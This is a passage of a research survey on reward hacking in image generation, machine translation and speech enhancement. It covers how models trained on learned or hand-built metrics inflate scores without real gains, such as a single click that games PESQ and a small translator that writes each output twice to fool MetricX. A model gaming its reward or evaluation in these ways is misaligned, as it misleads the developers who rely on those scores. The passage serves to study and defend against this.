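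Models scored all of these benchmark images, GPT-4o for WISE and fine-tuned models for the paper's other two benchmarks. Human judgement entered only through the labels on clean and flawed images. Since ArtifactReward is also a vision-language model answering a question about realism, part of the gain in realism may be agreement between two similar models. The gains were also less consistent on one of the other benchmarks, where the 7-billion-parameter model trained on HPS and ArtifactReward scored 0.973, still below the untrained model's 0.981.

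### Same preferences, different failures

The bias may come from the human choices behind a reward model or from the network that learned them. In *DiT-Reward*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a new reward model on the same mixture of preference data as HPSv3, a later version of HPS, which makes the two models useful to compare. HPSv3 is built on a vision-language model, and DiT-Reward on an image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. The two predict people's choices on HPSv3's own test set almost equally well, with accuracies of 77.6% for DiT-Reward and 76.9% for HPSv3.

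The researchers then trained two copies of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, one on each reward, with the same settings and a KL penalty. Every 60 steps, GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Flash rated images for 2,048 prompts on a scale of 1 to 10.

Visible reward hacking appeared at a similar stage in both runs, and the researchers mark step 1,020 as a common reference point. In both, faces and objects became stiff and turned to face the viewer, invented details accumulated, and the images drifted from their prompts towards a few favoured styles. The HPSv3 run also produced excessive saturation and contrast, sometimes with impossible colours and shapes. The DiT-Reward run kept the overall structure better, but its images could have muted colours and unrequested faces. A developer who checks only for bright colours could therefore miss hacking under some rewards.

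The similar timing suggests that the preference data or the training method affects when hacking begins, but each reward had only one run and the researchers judged the onset by eye. The different symptoms are better evidence that the underlying network matters, since the data and training settings were the same. Yang and colleagues suggest that a network built for generating images captures structure better, while a vision-language model is better at following text.

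The size of the reward's rise was a poor guide to how much the images improved. In the DiT-Reward run, the average reward rose from −0.94 to 5.06. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 6-point gap predicts that people would choose the higher-scoring image more than 99% of the time. But GPT-5's average rating over 18 checkpoints was 7.41, compared with 7.29 for the untrained model. The reward also kept rising after the outside ratings had peaked. GPT-5's average for the HPSv3 run was 7.18, below the untrained model, even though nearly all of the rated checkpoints came before step 1,020. Gemini-3-Flash's averages were higher than the untrained model's 6.53 in both runs, at 7.02 for DiT-Reward and 6.61 for HPSv3.

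### Signs of hacking in other generators

Colour changes are a common symptom elsewhere too. *DeRaDiff* (2026) describes reward hacking in SD-XL as drastic changes in contrast, vibrancy and colour. Rewards can also change a picture's content. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) found that its reward model favoured images with people, and the generator began adding human figures to scenes that didn't call for any. The generator also drifted towards anime and illustration when the prompt didn't specify a realistic picture.

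When a reward measures only one quality of an image, even a concrete one, optimising for it can make the others worse. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a reward for legible text. For a prompt about a storefront with a word written on it, ordinary reinforcement learning produced noisy, unrealistic pictures with blurry backgrounds. Broad preference scores have the opposite problem, in that they can overlook specific errors. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) shows an image optimised for HPSv3 that scores well but violates details of its prompt.

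*CAST* (2026) argues that preference models are no longer much use for training strong generators because their scores barely vary. Across 307,772 images from four such generators, PickScore's standard deviation was less than 5% of its mean, compared with around 20% for GenEval 2, which checks each element of the prompt separately. But preference scores have no fixed zero point and GRPO rescales them within each group, so a small spread relative to the mean does not by itself make a reward useless. A more direct test would compare PickScore with human choices between images from these generators.

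### A test with human votes

Evidence from human evaluation in this field is often limited. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a study with 17 evaluators, which it describes as too small for firm conclusions. The only human evaluation for *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026) was internal, by the paper's own authors.

Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) used far more human data in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*. Several of them work at Arena, a site where people compare images from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. They trained a reward model on about 5 million of these votes and used it to tune FLUX.2-dev, a strong open generator with 32 billion parameters.

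Even a preference reward based on that many votes brought no clear benefit when used alone. The researchers evaluated five checkpoints and reported the best, which beat the original model in 50.7% of comparisons judged by Gemini-3.5-Flash and 41.7% of those judged by GPT-5.4. On faithfulness to the prompt, the tuned model lost more often than it won, and it got worse as training continued. A second generator, Ideogram-4, did much worse, winning 26.6% and 28.5% of comparisons, even with an added reward for legible text. Ban and colleagues suggest that a single preference score lets gains in appearance compensate for missing content.

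Adding checklist-based rewards for prompt details improved the tuned FLUX.2-dev. With these rewards in place, more human data helped modestly. The tuned model won 53.7% of Gemini's comparisons when the preference reward was based on 10,000 votes, and 64.2% when it was based on about 5.6 million.

The researchers also examined 205 of this improved model's failures and found that it repeatedly added garbled text nobody had requested, for example on a napkin, and replaced illustration styles with photographic realism. A prompt for a picture in the style of the children's illustrator Elsa Beskow produced something close to a photograph. This is the reverse of the drift towards anime in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, so a developer should look for unrequested changes of style in any direction.

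Arena's users then voted on the final version without knowing which model had made which image. Its Elo rating on the site was 1,202, compared with 1,133 for the original, which corresponds to winning about 60% of direct comparisons. The win rates from the two model judges had been 66% (Gemini) and 57% (GPT-5.4), so both had the right direction and roughly the right size. The training prompts also came from Arena, so the advantage may be smaller on other prompts. Gemini's win rate fell to 60% on prompts from a different benchmark.

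The vote did not include the models tuned on the preference reward alone, so the finding that they were no better than the original, or worse, comes only from the two model judges.

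## Machine translation selected or trained with neural metrics

Human evaluation is more common in machine translation than in image generation, where studies often lack human judgements of the tuned model. Trained annotators often mark each error in a translation, and together these practices make the gap between metric scores and human judgement easier to measure. Developers use learned metrics such as MetricX, COMET and BLEURT, usually called neural metrics, both to pick one translation from many and to train the translation model.

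### Picking one translation from many

Greedy decoding produces a single translation by always taking the most likely next token. Selection methods instead sample many translations of a sentence and choose one.

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding chooses by consensus. There is no human reference to compare with, so each candidate takes a turn as a stand-in reference for the others. Suppose a model produces three translations of a notice on a shop door:

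- **A:** "The shop closes at six."
- **B:** "The shop shuts at six."
- **C:** "The shop is closed for six days."

The metric scores every candidate against every other one. With invented scores, the result might be:

| Candidate | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.90 | – | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.40 | – | 0.45 |

MBR decoding returns A, which has the highest average. This works well when the model's mistakes differ between samples, because a wrong translation then has little in common with the rest, but it works badly when the model tends to repeat the same mistake. If the notice actually says that the shop is closed for six days, C is correct but MBR decoding still returns A. Metrics such as MetricX and BLEURT compare only the two translations, so the source sentence doesn't affect the choice.

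The alternative to MBR decoding is best-of-n selection with a reference-free metric, which translation researchers call a quality estimation (QE) metric. QE selection takes much less compute, since 128 candidates need only 128 scores, compared with about 16,000 for MBR decoding.

Any blind spot in the metric affects which candidate is chosen. Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, used MBR decoding to look for blind spots in COMET. They found that COMET was not sensitive enough to wrong numbers and names, and that extra training on artificial errors did not fully fix this. A metric with this weakness might give "closes at six" and "closes at five" nearly the same score.

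### Higher scores without better translations

Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, tested whether people agree that translations selected with metrics are better. They sampled 128 translations of each sentence from Gemini 1.0 Pro, a Google model now several generations old, and chose among them with many metrics. The table shows average scores over 14 language pairs. Lower is better for MetricX, which predicts an error penalty from 0 to 25, and higher is better for the other metrics.

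| Translation chosen by | MetricX | XCOMET-XXL | CometKiwi-XXL | BLEURT | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1.58 | 82.3 | 76.8 | 77.3 | 57.2 |
| MBR with MetricX | 0.656 | 85.5 | 79.0 | 76.6 | 50.3 |
| MBR with XCOMET-XXL | 1.25 | 89.9 | 80.8 | 76.6 | 50.4 |
| QE with CometKiwi-XXL | 1.43 | 86.6 | 85.5 | 76.7 | 51.7 |
| MBR with chrF | 1.54 | 82.6 | 77.6 | 77.8 | 58.6 |

Each metric's highest score went to translations it had helped to select. But MBR decoding with MetricX also raised scores on XCOMET-XXL and CometKiwi-XXL, which were not used in the selection. Some earlier work had assumed that such a gain must reflect a real improvement in translation. BLEURT fell slightly and chrF fell a lot, but a developer could easily attribute the drop in chrF to paraphrasing.

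The human evaluation covered translation from English into German, Hindi, Malayalam, Hausa and Swahili, and from Chinese into English. For 400 source segments in each language pair, raters marked the errors in every version, and the errors added up to a penalty from 0 to 25. The same rater judged all versions of a segment, so the rater's strictness affected them equally.

Selection with a single metric generally did no better than greedy decoding. In four cases it was significantly worse:

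- MBR with MetricX, from Chinese into English
- QE selection with MetricX-QE, the reference-free version of MetricX, from English into Malayalam
- MBR with IndicCOMET, a version of COMET for Indian languages, also into Malayalam
- QE selection with AfriCOMET-QE, a version for African languages, from English into Swahili

Other neural metrics scored the translations in these four cases as significantly better than the greedy ones.

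For Chinese user reviews, MBR with MetricX cut the average penalty for fluency errors from 0.51 to 0.22, but the penalty for accuracy errors rose from 1.23 to 2.36. The total penalty rose from 2.28 to 2.93.

An ensemble of metrics did perform significantly better than greedy decoding overall, and it was the best system in five of the six language pairs. For each sentence, every metric ranked the 128 candidates, and the system returned the one with the best average rank. This ensemble, the most successful of those tested, used the metrics whose licences allow commercial use, including MetricX, COMET and BLEURT and older measures such as BLEU and chrF. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that each metric is biased towards different bad translations, so when one metric overrates a candidate, the others rank it poorly.

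They also measured how well the metrics agreed with the raters on these translations. When MetricX scored them as it does in MBR decoding, its Kendall's tau was 0.29 for Chinese–English and 0.09 for English–German. If there were no ties, MetricX would have ranked the better of two translations first about 64% and 54% of the time. The sample is biased because some metric had already selected most of the translations, but selection depends on close comparisons like these.

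### "The seller said not yet"

One Chinese review describes a phone call to ask whether an order had shipped. In the next sentence, the seller replied, roughly, that it had not shipped yet and could only be sent in the afternoon. The greedy translation of that sentence was "The seller said not yet, and it will be shipped in the afternoon." The rater gave it 1 penalty point, for fluency.

MBR decoding with MetricX and with XCOMET-XXL chose a version in which the sellers "don't have it in stock yet". This is good English and plausible for a seller to say, but it isn't in the source. The rater gave this version 11 penalty points, 10 of them for accuracy.

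The table compares the scores of the two translations.

| Scored by | Greedy translation | "In stock" translation | Which one scored better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rater (lower is better) | 1 | 11 | Greedy |
| MetricX (lower is better) | 0.659 | 0.259 | "In stock" |
| XCOMET-XXL | 0.999 | 1.000 | "In stock" |
| CometKiwi-XXL | 0.83 | 0.70 | Greedy |
| COMET | 0.74 | 0.68 | Greedy |

The MetricX and XCOMET-XXL scores here were computed against the human reference, so poor stand-in references do not fully explain the mistake. Both metrics gave the same wrong result, so a developer who had selected with one and checked with the other would have seen an apparent improvement.

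The ensemble avoided the error. Its choice was almost the same as the greedy translation, but it lost a second fluency point for leaving out the "and". In this case the ensemble was safer than MetricX but no better than greedy decoding. The best translations were the ones chosen by CometKiwi-XXL and MetricX-QE, and they had no errors.

### Why earlier studies found a benefit

Several studies from 2022 and 2023 found that people preferred translations selected with a single metric to greedy ones. Kovacs and colleagues think their results differ because greedy translations have improved. Raters in the earlier studies preferred the human references to the machine's output, but in the newer study greedy translations from Gemini beat the human references in all six language pairs. If selection used to help mainly by making clumsy translations more fluent, a model that already writes fluently has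 little to gain from it, and the loss of accuracy matters more.

They add that a metric like MetricX doesn't use the source sentence during MBR decoding, so fluent but invented content can be selected if it occurs in many candidates. That can't be the whole explanation, because QE metrics use the source and selecting with them didn't generally help either. Kovacs and colleagues also checked whether unfamiliar kinds of text, such as speech transcripts and social media posts, caused the problem, and found no clear pattern.

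The explanation fits the shift from fluency errors to accuracy errors, but it remains a hypothesis. Testing it would require running the same selection methods on an older, less fluent model with the same raters. The study used only one translation model, and only one rater judged each translation.

### Training on a quality estimate

Training can exploit a metric's errors more thoroughly than selection can, as shown by the universal translations that received high BLEURT scores. QE metrics are especially tempting as rewards because they don't need human translations, which are scarce for many languages.

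Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Mending the Holes*, trained models to translate among about 100 languages using only untranslated text. Their base reward was the reference-free mode of a newer MetricX, with the sign reversed so that scores run from −25 to 0 and higher is better. For an English sentence about safety in gymnastics that should have been translated into Chinese, it gave high scores to several bad outputs:

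- **Wrong language:** a translation into Korean scored −2.36.
- **No translation:** an English paraphrase scored −3.08.
- **Additions:** a Chinese translation with an invented remark about athletes not having to worry about safety scored −2.05.

They report that an exact copy of the source can even get a perfect score. Not every QE metric has this weakness. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, found that CometKiwi-XL scored human translations 0.55 on average and copies of the source only 0.23.

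A stranger failure occurred with a model of only 0.5 billion parameters, which learned to write every translation twice. MetricX accepts an optional reference as extra text after the translation, so the second copy apparently served as a reference that the first copy matched perfectly. The larger models did not do this.

When the researchers trained LLaMAX, an 8-billion-parameter translation model, on MetricX alone, 92% of its outputs were in the wrong language, compared with 8% before training. To prevent this, they developed a combined reward called WALAR:

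reward = −25 if the output is in the wrong language
reward = MetricX + 20 × F1 otherwise

The F1 term measures how well the translation covers the source without adding to it. An embedding model matches source words with translation words. F1 again combines precision, here the share of translation words with a match, and recall, the share of source words with one. Suppose the source has 10 words. A 10-word translation in which every word has a match earns the full 20 points. If the translation adds 6 words that match nothing, precision falls to 10/16, F1 falls to 0.77 and the term is worth 15.4 points. This 4.6-point loss is larger than the small differences in MetricX among the bad outputs above.

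Word matching creates a new loophole because a word copied from the source matches itself. The system therefore masks words in other languages before counting matches.

The weight of 20 came from a comparison in which the metrics disagreed. The table shows LLaMAX trained with the language check and different weights. spBLEU is a version of BLEU that counts pieces of words, so it works across many languages.

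| Weight of F1 | spBLEU | XCOMET | MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.88 | 73.58 | −4.38 |
| 5 | 18.32 | 73.99 | −4.82 |
| 20 | 19.71 | 72.53 | −5.27 |
| 25 | 16.66 | 71.09 | −5.35 |

The MetricX score was best with no word matching, the XCOMET score with a word-matching weight of 5, and the spBLEU score with a weight of 20. Liu and colleagues relied on spBLEU because training on a neural metric may have inflated the neural scores. The length of the outputs supports this choice. Human references averaged 62 tokens, while the model's translations averaged 79 with the language check alone and 65 with the full reward. But LLaMAX's translations already averaged 83 tokens before training, so the reward without word matching mostly failed to correct the excess length rather than causing it. No human raters compared the different weights.

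People compared the final model with the original LLaMAX in two language pairs. From Azerbaijani into Portuguese, they preferred the new model's translation in 42% of cases and called 34% ties, which leaves about 24% for the original. From English into Kannada, they preferred the new model in 51% of cases and called 39% ties. Across 1,414 translation directions, the average score from Gemini 3 Flash as a judge rose from 57 to 67. Some of that gain must come from the new model using the right language more often, because the researchers gave wrong-language outputs the minimum score. For translation into Swahili, the share of outputs in the right language rose from 83% to nearly 100%.

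### Word overlap falling while the reward rises

A similar disagreement between metrics can appear during training. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Translation with Thought*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason before it translates. When the reward for quality came only from COMET or CometKiwi, it kept rising while BLEU fell rapidly. They attribute this to reward hacking and report that the model wrote vague paraphrases or copied words from the source.

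A fall in BLEU does not prove hacking, because a good paraphrase also loses word overlap. Copied source words are better evidence, since no reader of a translation wants them. Ye and colleagues changed the reward to

quality reward = BLEU + COMET

with both on a scale from 0 to 1, and all the scores then rose together. This keeps the model closer to the wording of the references.

The evaluation can't show how much the translations improved, because its quality score is the average of BLEU, COMET and CometKiwi, and the model was trained with the first two as its reward. The 14-billion-parameter version scored 66.6 on the kinds of text it had trained on and GPT-5 scored 66.1, but GPT-5 had not been tuned to raise BLEU and COMET on similar text. A translation expert commented on ten examples of the model's reasoning, which is too few to measure the improvement.

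Training on reference-free scores doesn't always cause a collapse, however. *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* (Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa, 2026) trained two sizes of NLLB, a dedicated translation model from Meta, to translate from English into 13 languages. The reward was the average of the CometKiwi score and the cosine similarity between the LaBSE embeddings of the source and the translation. LaBSE places sentences with the same meaning close together, whatever their language. An untranslated copy would get a perfect LaBSE score, so this reward looks easy to hack.

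Yet chrF++, a word-overlap metric that was not part of the reward, rose for all 13 languages at both model sizes. The gains ranged from about 0.1 points to 5 points (for Traditional Chinese) and were largest where the original model was weak. A model that had learned to copy English could not have made these gains. NLLB was built only to translate and receives the target language as a code, so it probably produces few copies of the English text for training to reinforce.

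The paper also presents gains on COMET-22 as independent evidence, but COMET-22 is a weaker check than chrF++ because it belongs to the same family as CometKiwi. For Yoruba, the larger model gained 0.12 on chrF++ but lost slightly on COMET-22, which Garcia-Estrada and colleagues consider a sign of reward hacking. In a small human study of four languages, people noticed the large gains but not the small ones.

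### The automatic and human rankings at WMT25

In 2025, the WMT evaluation campaign ranked the same systems first by metrics and then by human judgement. For most language pairs, the automatic ranking combined MetricX, XCOMET, CometKiwi and two language models prompted as judges, GPT-4.1 and Command A. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, warned that the automatic ranking might favour systems that choose their outputs by MBR decoding or quality estimation. They also noted that developers had optimised some systems for metrics used in the ranking, and that some teams had used the judging prompt as a reward.

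Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter system, came first in every language pair but one in the automatic ranking. For the official ranking, annotators marked errors and gave each passage a score from 0 to 100. They rated Shy-hunyuan-MT well below the best systems, and its highest place was between first and third, for English–Korean. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the other systems in 14 language pairs.

Other systems also changed rank by a lot. The table gives each system's rank among the systems that people judged in the same language pair. A range means the systems in those places could not be separated by their human scores.

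| System | Language pair | Automatic place | Human place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command A | English–Egyptian Arabic | 15 | 3 |
| IRB-MT | English–Egyptian Arabic | 17 | 7 |
| KIKIS | English–Japanese | 6 | 13–16 |
| Laniqo | English–Estonian | 8 | 12–17 |

In2x came second for English–Japanese in the automatic ranking, but its best human place in any language pair was 9–16.

The organisers' summary of methods gives evidence of optimisation for the metrics in only some of the systems that fell. It lists MBR decoding for In2x, and both MBR decoding and quality estimation for Laniqo. For KIKIS it lists only prompting, reasoning and combining several outputs. For Shy-hunyuan-MT it lists fine-tuning and preference tuning, but the preferences may not have come from a metric. The rises in Egyptian Arabic may have a different cause, because metrics trained mostly on standard Arabic could underrate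 good translations into the dialect.

The individual scores behind the automatic ranking show where it went wrong on Shy-hunyuan-MT. Every trained metric in the ranking scored Shy-hunyuan-MT above Gemini 2.5 Pro for translation from English into Egyptian Arabic, Czech, Estonian, Icelandic, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Serbian. GPT-4.1 scored Gemini higher for all nine languages. The trained metrics agreed, as MetricX and XCOMET-XXL had on the seller's reply, and averaging their scores with those of the two judges did not correct the order.

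Systems that choose outputs with a metric can still rank well in human evaluation. Algharb used both MBR decoding and quality estimation, and ranked first in the human evaluation for English–Chinese. Wenyiil also used both, and ranked between first and third for English–Ukrainian.

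## Speech enhancement trained to raise a quality score

Translation metrics such as MetricX learn from human ratings, but engineers designed the best-known score in speech enhancement, the task of removing noise from recordings, by hand. The International Telecommunication Union's *Perceptual evaluation of speech quality (PESQ)* (2001) made this score a standard for testing telephone networks. A model trained to raise PESQ can still exploit its errors, just as it can exploit those of a learned metric. Some developers also train on a learned metric, a neural network that imitates PESQ.

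### What PESQ computes

PESQ compares a processed recording with the clean original. Researchers usually have the original, because they make their noisy recordings by adding noise to clean speech. The computation has four steps:

1. Bring both recordings to the same level and align them in time.
2. Convert each into a map of loudness over time and frequency that approximates human hearing.
3. Measure the differences between the two maps.
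4. Add up the differences and convert the total to a mean opinion score (MOS), the average rating from 1 to 5 that listeners would give.

The ITU deleted the PESQ standard as out of date on 5 January 2024 and refers users to its successor, POLQA. Researchers have mostly ignored this. *Navigating PESQ* (Torcoli, Halimeh and Habets, 2025) found over 4,600 Google Scholar results for PESQ in 2024 and little more than 100 for POLQA. It also found that PESQ's correlation with listeners' ratings was between 0.73 and 0.85 in two tests of enhancement systems, but 0.28 in a third test, which included a system optimised for PESQ.

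### Two ways to train on it

Some steps in the original PESQ code have no usable gradient, so developers can't train an enhancer by differentiating through it. One solution is to rewrite those steps. The torch-pesq package, for example, skips the time alignment and simplifies the level alignment. According to Torcoli and colleagues, its scores typically differ from the official ones by about 0.14, though the difference is much larger for some recordings.

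The other solution is to train the imitator, as Fu, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *MetricGAN*, did. Let x be the noisy recording, y the clean one and G(x) the enhancer's output. Q is the real PESQ score, rescaled so that 1 is perfect, and D is the imitator's estimate of it. The two networks minimise

imitator's loss = (D(y, y) − 1)² + (D(G(x), y) − Q(G(x), y))²
enhancer's loss = (D(G(x), y) − 1)²

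If an output's rescaled PESQ is 0.6 and the imitator estimates 0.7, the imitator's error adds 0.01 to its loss, and the enhancer's loss is 0.09. The two networks train alternately because the enhancer's outputs keep changing, and the imitator is accurate only for outputs like those it has trained on. Using the imitator adds a second source of error, since its estimate of PESQ can be wrong and PESQ itself can be an inaccurate measure of quality.

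In the first results, fifteen listeners preferred the PESQ-trained enhancer to two others with the same architecture. That enhancer could only turn frequencies down, by multiplying each one's strength by a number between 0.05 and 1. This may have protected it by leaving it few ways to add artefacts.

### The PESQetarian

Later enhancers have more freedom. In *The PESQetarian*, De Oliveira, Welker and colleagues (2024) trained one on torch-pesq alone to show what could go wrong. On the standard VoiceBank-DEMAND benchmark, its PESQ was 3.82, which would have counted as state of the art. The same network trained to minimise ordinary waveform error reached 2.78. But the PESQ-trained network added high-pitched artefacts, and ten audio experts rated its output worst, below even the unprocessed noisy recordings.

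The researchers trained another network to raise PESQ while distorting the signal as much as possible. It learned to put a very loud click at the start of each recording. They then added a click without using a network, by setting the first sample of each noisy recording to 666, where normal values lie between −1 and 1, and changing nothing else. Average PESQ rose from 1.97 to 3.46, enough for fourth place on a public leaderboard at the time. The click corrupts PESQ's estimate of the recording's level, which makes PESQ greatly underestimate the noise. The click does not lower the score because a later step multiplies the first sample by zero.

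These cases were deliberately extreme. Practical systems add PESQ as a small term to an ordinary loss. *Investigating training objective for flow matching-based speech enhancement* (2025) does this, while acknowledging that optimising PESQ directly can cause unnatural distortions.

### Small doses of PESQ

De Oliveira, Peer and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptual Quality Loss or Loss of Perceptual Quality?*, tested whether such a small term is harmless. They used three published versions of SB-SGMSE+, a diffusion-based enhancer, trained with a torch-pesq weight of 0, 0.0005 or 0.001. The table shows average scores on VoiceBank-DEMAND, which matches the training data.

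| Measure | Noisy input | No PESQ | Medium weight | High weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PESQ | 1.97 | 2.91 | 3.56 | 3.73 |
| Signal-to-distortion ratio (dB) | 8.44 | 19.43 | 13.21 | 7.70 |
| Segmental signal-to-noise ratio (dB) | 1.68 | 10.18 | 7.59 | 5.53 |
| POLQA | 3.23 | 4.32 | 4.40 | 4.22 |
| CBAK | 2.55 | 3.64 | 3.79 | 3.73 |

The signal-to-distortion ratio compares the energy of the clean speech in the output with the energy of everything else. Every 10 dB is a factor of ten, so the fall from 19.43 dB to 7.70 dB means roughly 15 times as much distortion relative to the speech. By this measure, the high-weight outputs were slightly worse than the noisy input. But people may mind some kinds of distortion more than others, so the researchers also ran a listening test.

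Twelve audio experts in a soundproofed booth chose the better-sounding of two recordings without knowing which model had produced each. Each expert judged 48 pairs, plus eight used to screen for attention. Half of the recordings came from VoiceBank-DEMAND and half from EARS-WHAM, a harder dataset that the enhancers had not been trained on.

A Bradley–Terry model converted the choices into strengths of 0.534 for no PESQ, 0.371 for medium weight and 0.095 for high weight. The predicted chance that one version beats another is its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths, so the version without PESQ should beat the medium-weight one 59% of the time and the high-weight one 85% of the time. PESQ ranks the versions in the opposite order.

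The evidence is weaker against the medium weight than against the high one. On VoiceBank-DEMAND, the medium-weight version and the one without PESQ did about equally well, and listeners preferred the version without PESQ more clearly only on EARS-WHAM. POLQA, PESQ's official successor, scored the medium-weight version higher on both datasets, so it didn't reproduce the listeners' ranking either.

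### When the imitator lowers PESQ

The researchers trained the second system in the study, SEMamba, with and without the loss term from a MetricGAN-style imitator. On VoiceBank-DEMAND, the imitator raised PESQ from 3.35 to 3.42. On EARS-WHAM, it lowered PESQ from 2.21 to 2.16 and the signal-to-distortion ratio from 12.06 to 9.96 dB.

De Oliveira and colleagues suggest that the imitator generalised poorly because it was trained only on VoiceBank-DEMAND, a small dataset with a narrow range of noise levels. Its estimates for enhanced recordings were about 0.1 below the real PESQ on that dataset and about 0.4 below it on EARS-WHAM. The enhancer probably learned adjustments that raised PESQ only on recordings like those it was trained on. Torch-pesq, a fixed formula with no training data, still raised PESQ on EARS-WHAM from 1.85 to 2.32 at the high weight, which fits this explanation.

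Listeners preferred SEMamba without the imitator (p = .030). The calculation treats every judgement as independent, but each expert judged many pairs, so the p-value is probably somewhat too low.

The test has other limits. Experts with good headphones may notice artefacts that most people would miss. The test used only 30 recordings from each dataset and covered two systems trained on the same data. It also included no PESQ weight below 0.0005, so a smaller weight might still be harmless or even useful.

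### Other metrics that are mostly PESQ

Many enhancement papers report CSIG, CBAK and COVL beside PESQ. These scores predict listeners' ratings of speech distortion, background noise and overall quality, respectively. Each is a composite, a weighted sum of simpler measures, of the kind that *Evaluation of objective measures for speech enhancement* (Hu and Loizou, 2006) proposed. All three include PESQ, so training on PESQ raises them too, and they can't independently confirm that a model trained this way has improved.

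The weights alone don't show how much PESQ matters, because the components have different scales. A better guide is each component's share of the variance:

share of component i = wᵢ² × Var(mᵢ) / Σ wⱼ² × Var(mⱼ)

Here wᵢ is the component's weight and Var(mᵢ) is the variance of its scores across the recordings. Suppose PESQ has a weight of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.9 points, and segmental signal-to-noise ratio has a weight of 0.06 and a standard deviation of 5 dB. PESQ contributes (0.5 × 0.9)², or 0.2025, and segmental signal-to-noise ratio contributes (0.06 × 5)², or 0.09. PESQ's share is 0.2025/0.2925, or 69%.

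De Oliveira and colleagues found that, in their own data, PESQ accounted for 59% of the variance in CSIG, 69% in CBAK and 91% in COVL. This is why, in the earlier table, CBAK rose from 3.64 to 3.79 at the medium weight even though its other main component, the segmental signal-to-noise ratio, fell from 10.18 to 7.59 dB.

The formula ignores correlations between components, so the shares are approximate. A more direct check is to recompute the composite for the new model's outputs, but with the old model's PESQ scores. If the gain disappears, the improvement came from PESQ.

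### Learned opinion-score predictors as rewards

Developers now also train speech generators using rewards from networks that predict opinion scores without a clean reference. *Fine-Tuning Text-to-Speech Diffusion Models Using Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025), for example, uses the predictor UTMOS as its reward.

*The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards* (Asonitis, Zuluaga Gomez and colleagues, 2026) compared several such rewards on one text-to-speech model, Qwen3-TTS. Thirty people then made 300 comparisons between the resulting voices. The table shows the results for five rewards. SQUIM-PESQ is a network that estimates PESQ without a reference, and the mix combines Distill-MOS, UTMOSv2 and a speech recogniser's word error rate.

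| Reward | Its score before and after | Held-out UTMOS | Human Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.51 | 2098 ± 101 |
| SQUIM-PESQ | 4.11 → 4.37 | 3.54 | 2008 ± 98 |
| UTMOSv2 | 3.61 → 4.07 | 4.30 | 1915 ± 109 |
| DNSMOS | 3.51 → 3.71 | 4.41 | 2010 ± 98 |
| Distill-MOS | 4.68 → 4.82 | 4.48 | 2115 ± 94 |
| Equal-weight mix | 0.60 → 0.69 | 4.56 | 2125 ± 95 |

Every reward rose, but none produced a clear improvement for listeners. The intervals all overlap the untuned model's, so the apparent losses are uncertain too. One likely reason is that these predictors mostly detect defects, and the model's speech already had few. On pairs of clips from commercial systems, UTMOSv2 matched people's preferences only 52.8% of the time, compared with 52.4% for always picking the longer clip.

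Training on another predictor, SCOREQ, turned the speech into padding and cut the Elo rating to 1675. The paper presents this as reward hacking, but the reward appears to be an ordinary SCOREQ score with its sign reversed. The reported reward rose from −4.71 to −0.19, whereas SCOREQ scores usually run from 1 to 5, and other predictors scored the untuned speech at around 4.5. If the sign was reversed, training rewarded bad speech, and the collapse is not evidence of reward hacking.

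Training on DNSMOS did more harm in speech enhancement. In *Post-Training Speech Enhancement Language Models with Perceptual Rewards* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026), 21 people compared versions of one enhancer. The version trained on DNSMOS alone ranked last and beat the untuned model in only about a third of their comparisons. The version trained on a mix of DNSMOS, UTMOS and word accuracy ranked first and beat the untuned model 71% of the time. These percentages are rough, because about 210 judgements covered ten pairings. Still, the results suggest that whether a reward is safe to train on depends on the generator and the task as well as on the predictor.

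An enhancer trained on a mixed reward also needs a listening test. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *FlowSE-GRPO*, trained an enhancer on DNSMOS alone and considered the resulting score of 3.59 implausibly high. To fix this, they mixed three rewards, but the score still reached 3.55. They report only automatic scores, so it is unclear whether listeners would hear the improvement.

Speech quality predictors differ in how easily a generator can inflate their scores. In *How Hackable Is Your Speech Quality Metric?*, Alavi and Williamson (2026) trained a network to make small changes of a fixed size to encoded speech. They counted an attack as successful when the predicted opinion score rose by more than 0.3 and at least one independent measure got worse. The success rate was 90% for NISQA, 21% for SSL-MOS, 14% for DNSMOS and 6% for UTMOS. They ran no listening test, and the ranking applies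 only to this kind of attack.

They also trained an enhancer with SSL-MOS as the reward. SSL-MOS rose by 0.26 and NISQA by 0.34, while UTMOS barely changed, so a developer who checked the result with only NISQA and UTMOS would have seen no problem. However, the signal-to-distortion ratio fell by 6.1 dB, and PESQ, which was not a training target this time, fell by 0.23.

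## Limiting drift during optimisation

A developer can limit how far a generator exploits a metric's errors without knowing all of them. Optimising less takes the least work, followed by penalising the generator for moving away from its starting model. Combining several rewards takes more work, and retraining the reward on the generator's new outputs usually takes the most, because every round needs new labels.

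### Optimising less

Best-of-n selection with a small n needs no training and seldom reaches the rare outputs where a metric's worst errors occur. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) measured what a developer gives up by relying on this method alone. It compared the best of 16 images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, chosen by a vision-language model, with a single image from a version tuned by reinforcement learning that rewarded the right objects, counts, colours and positions.

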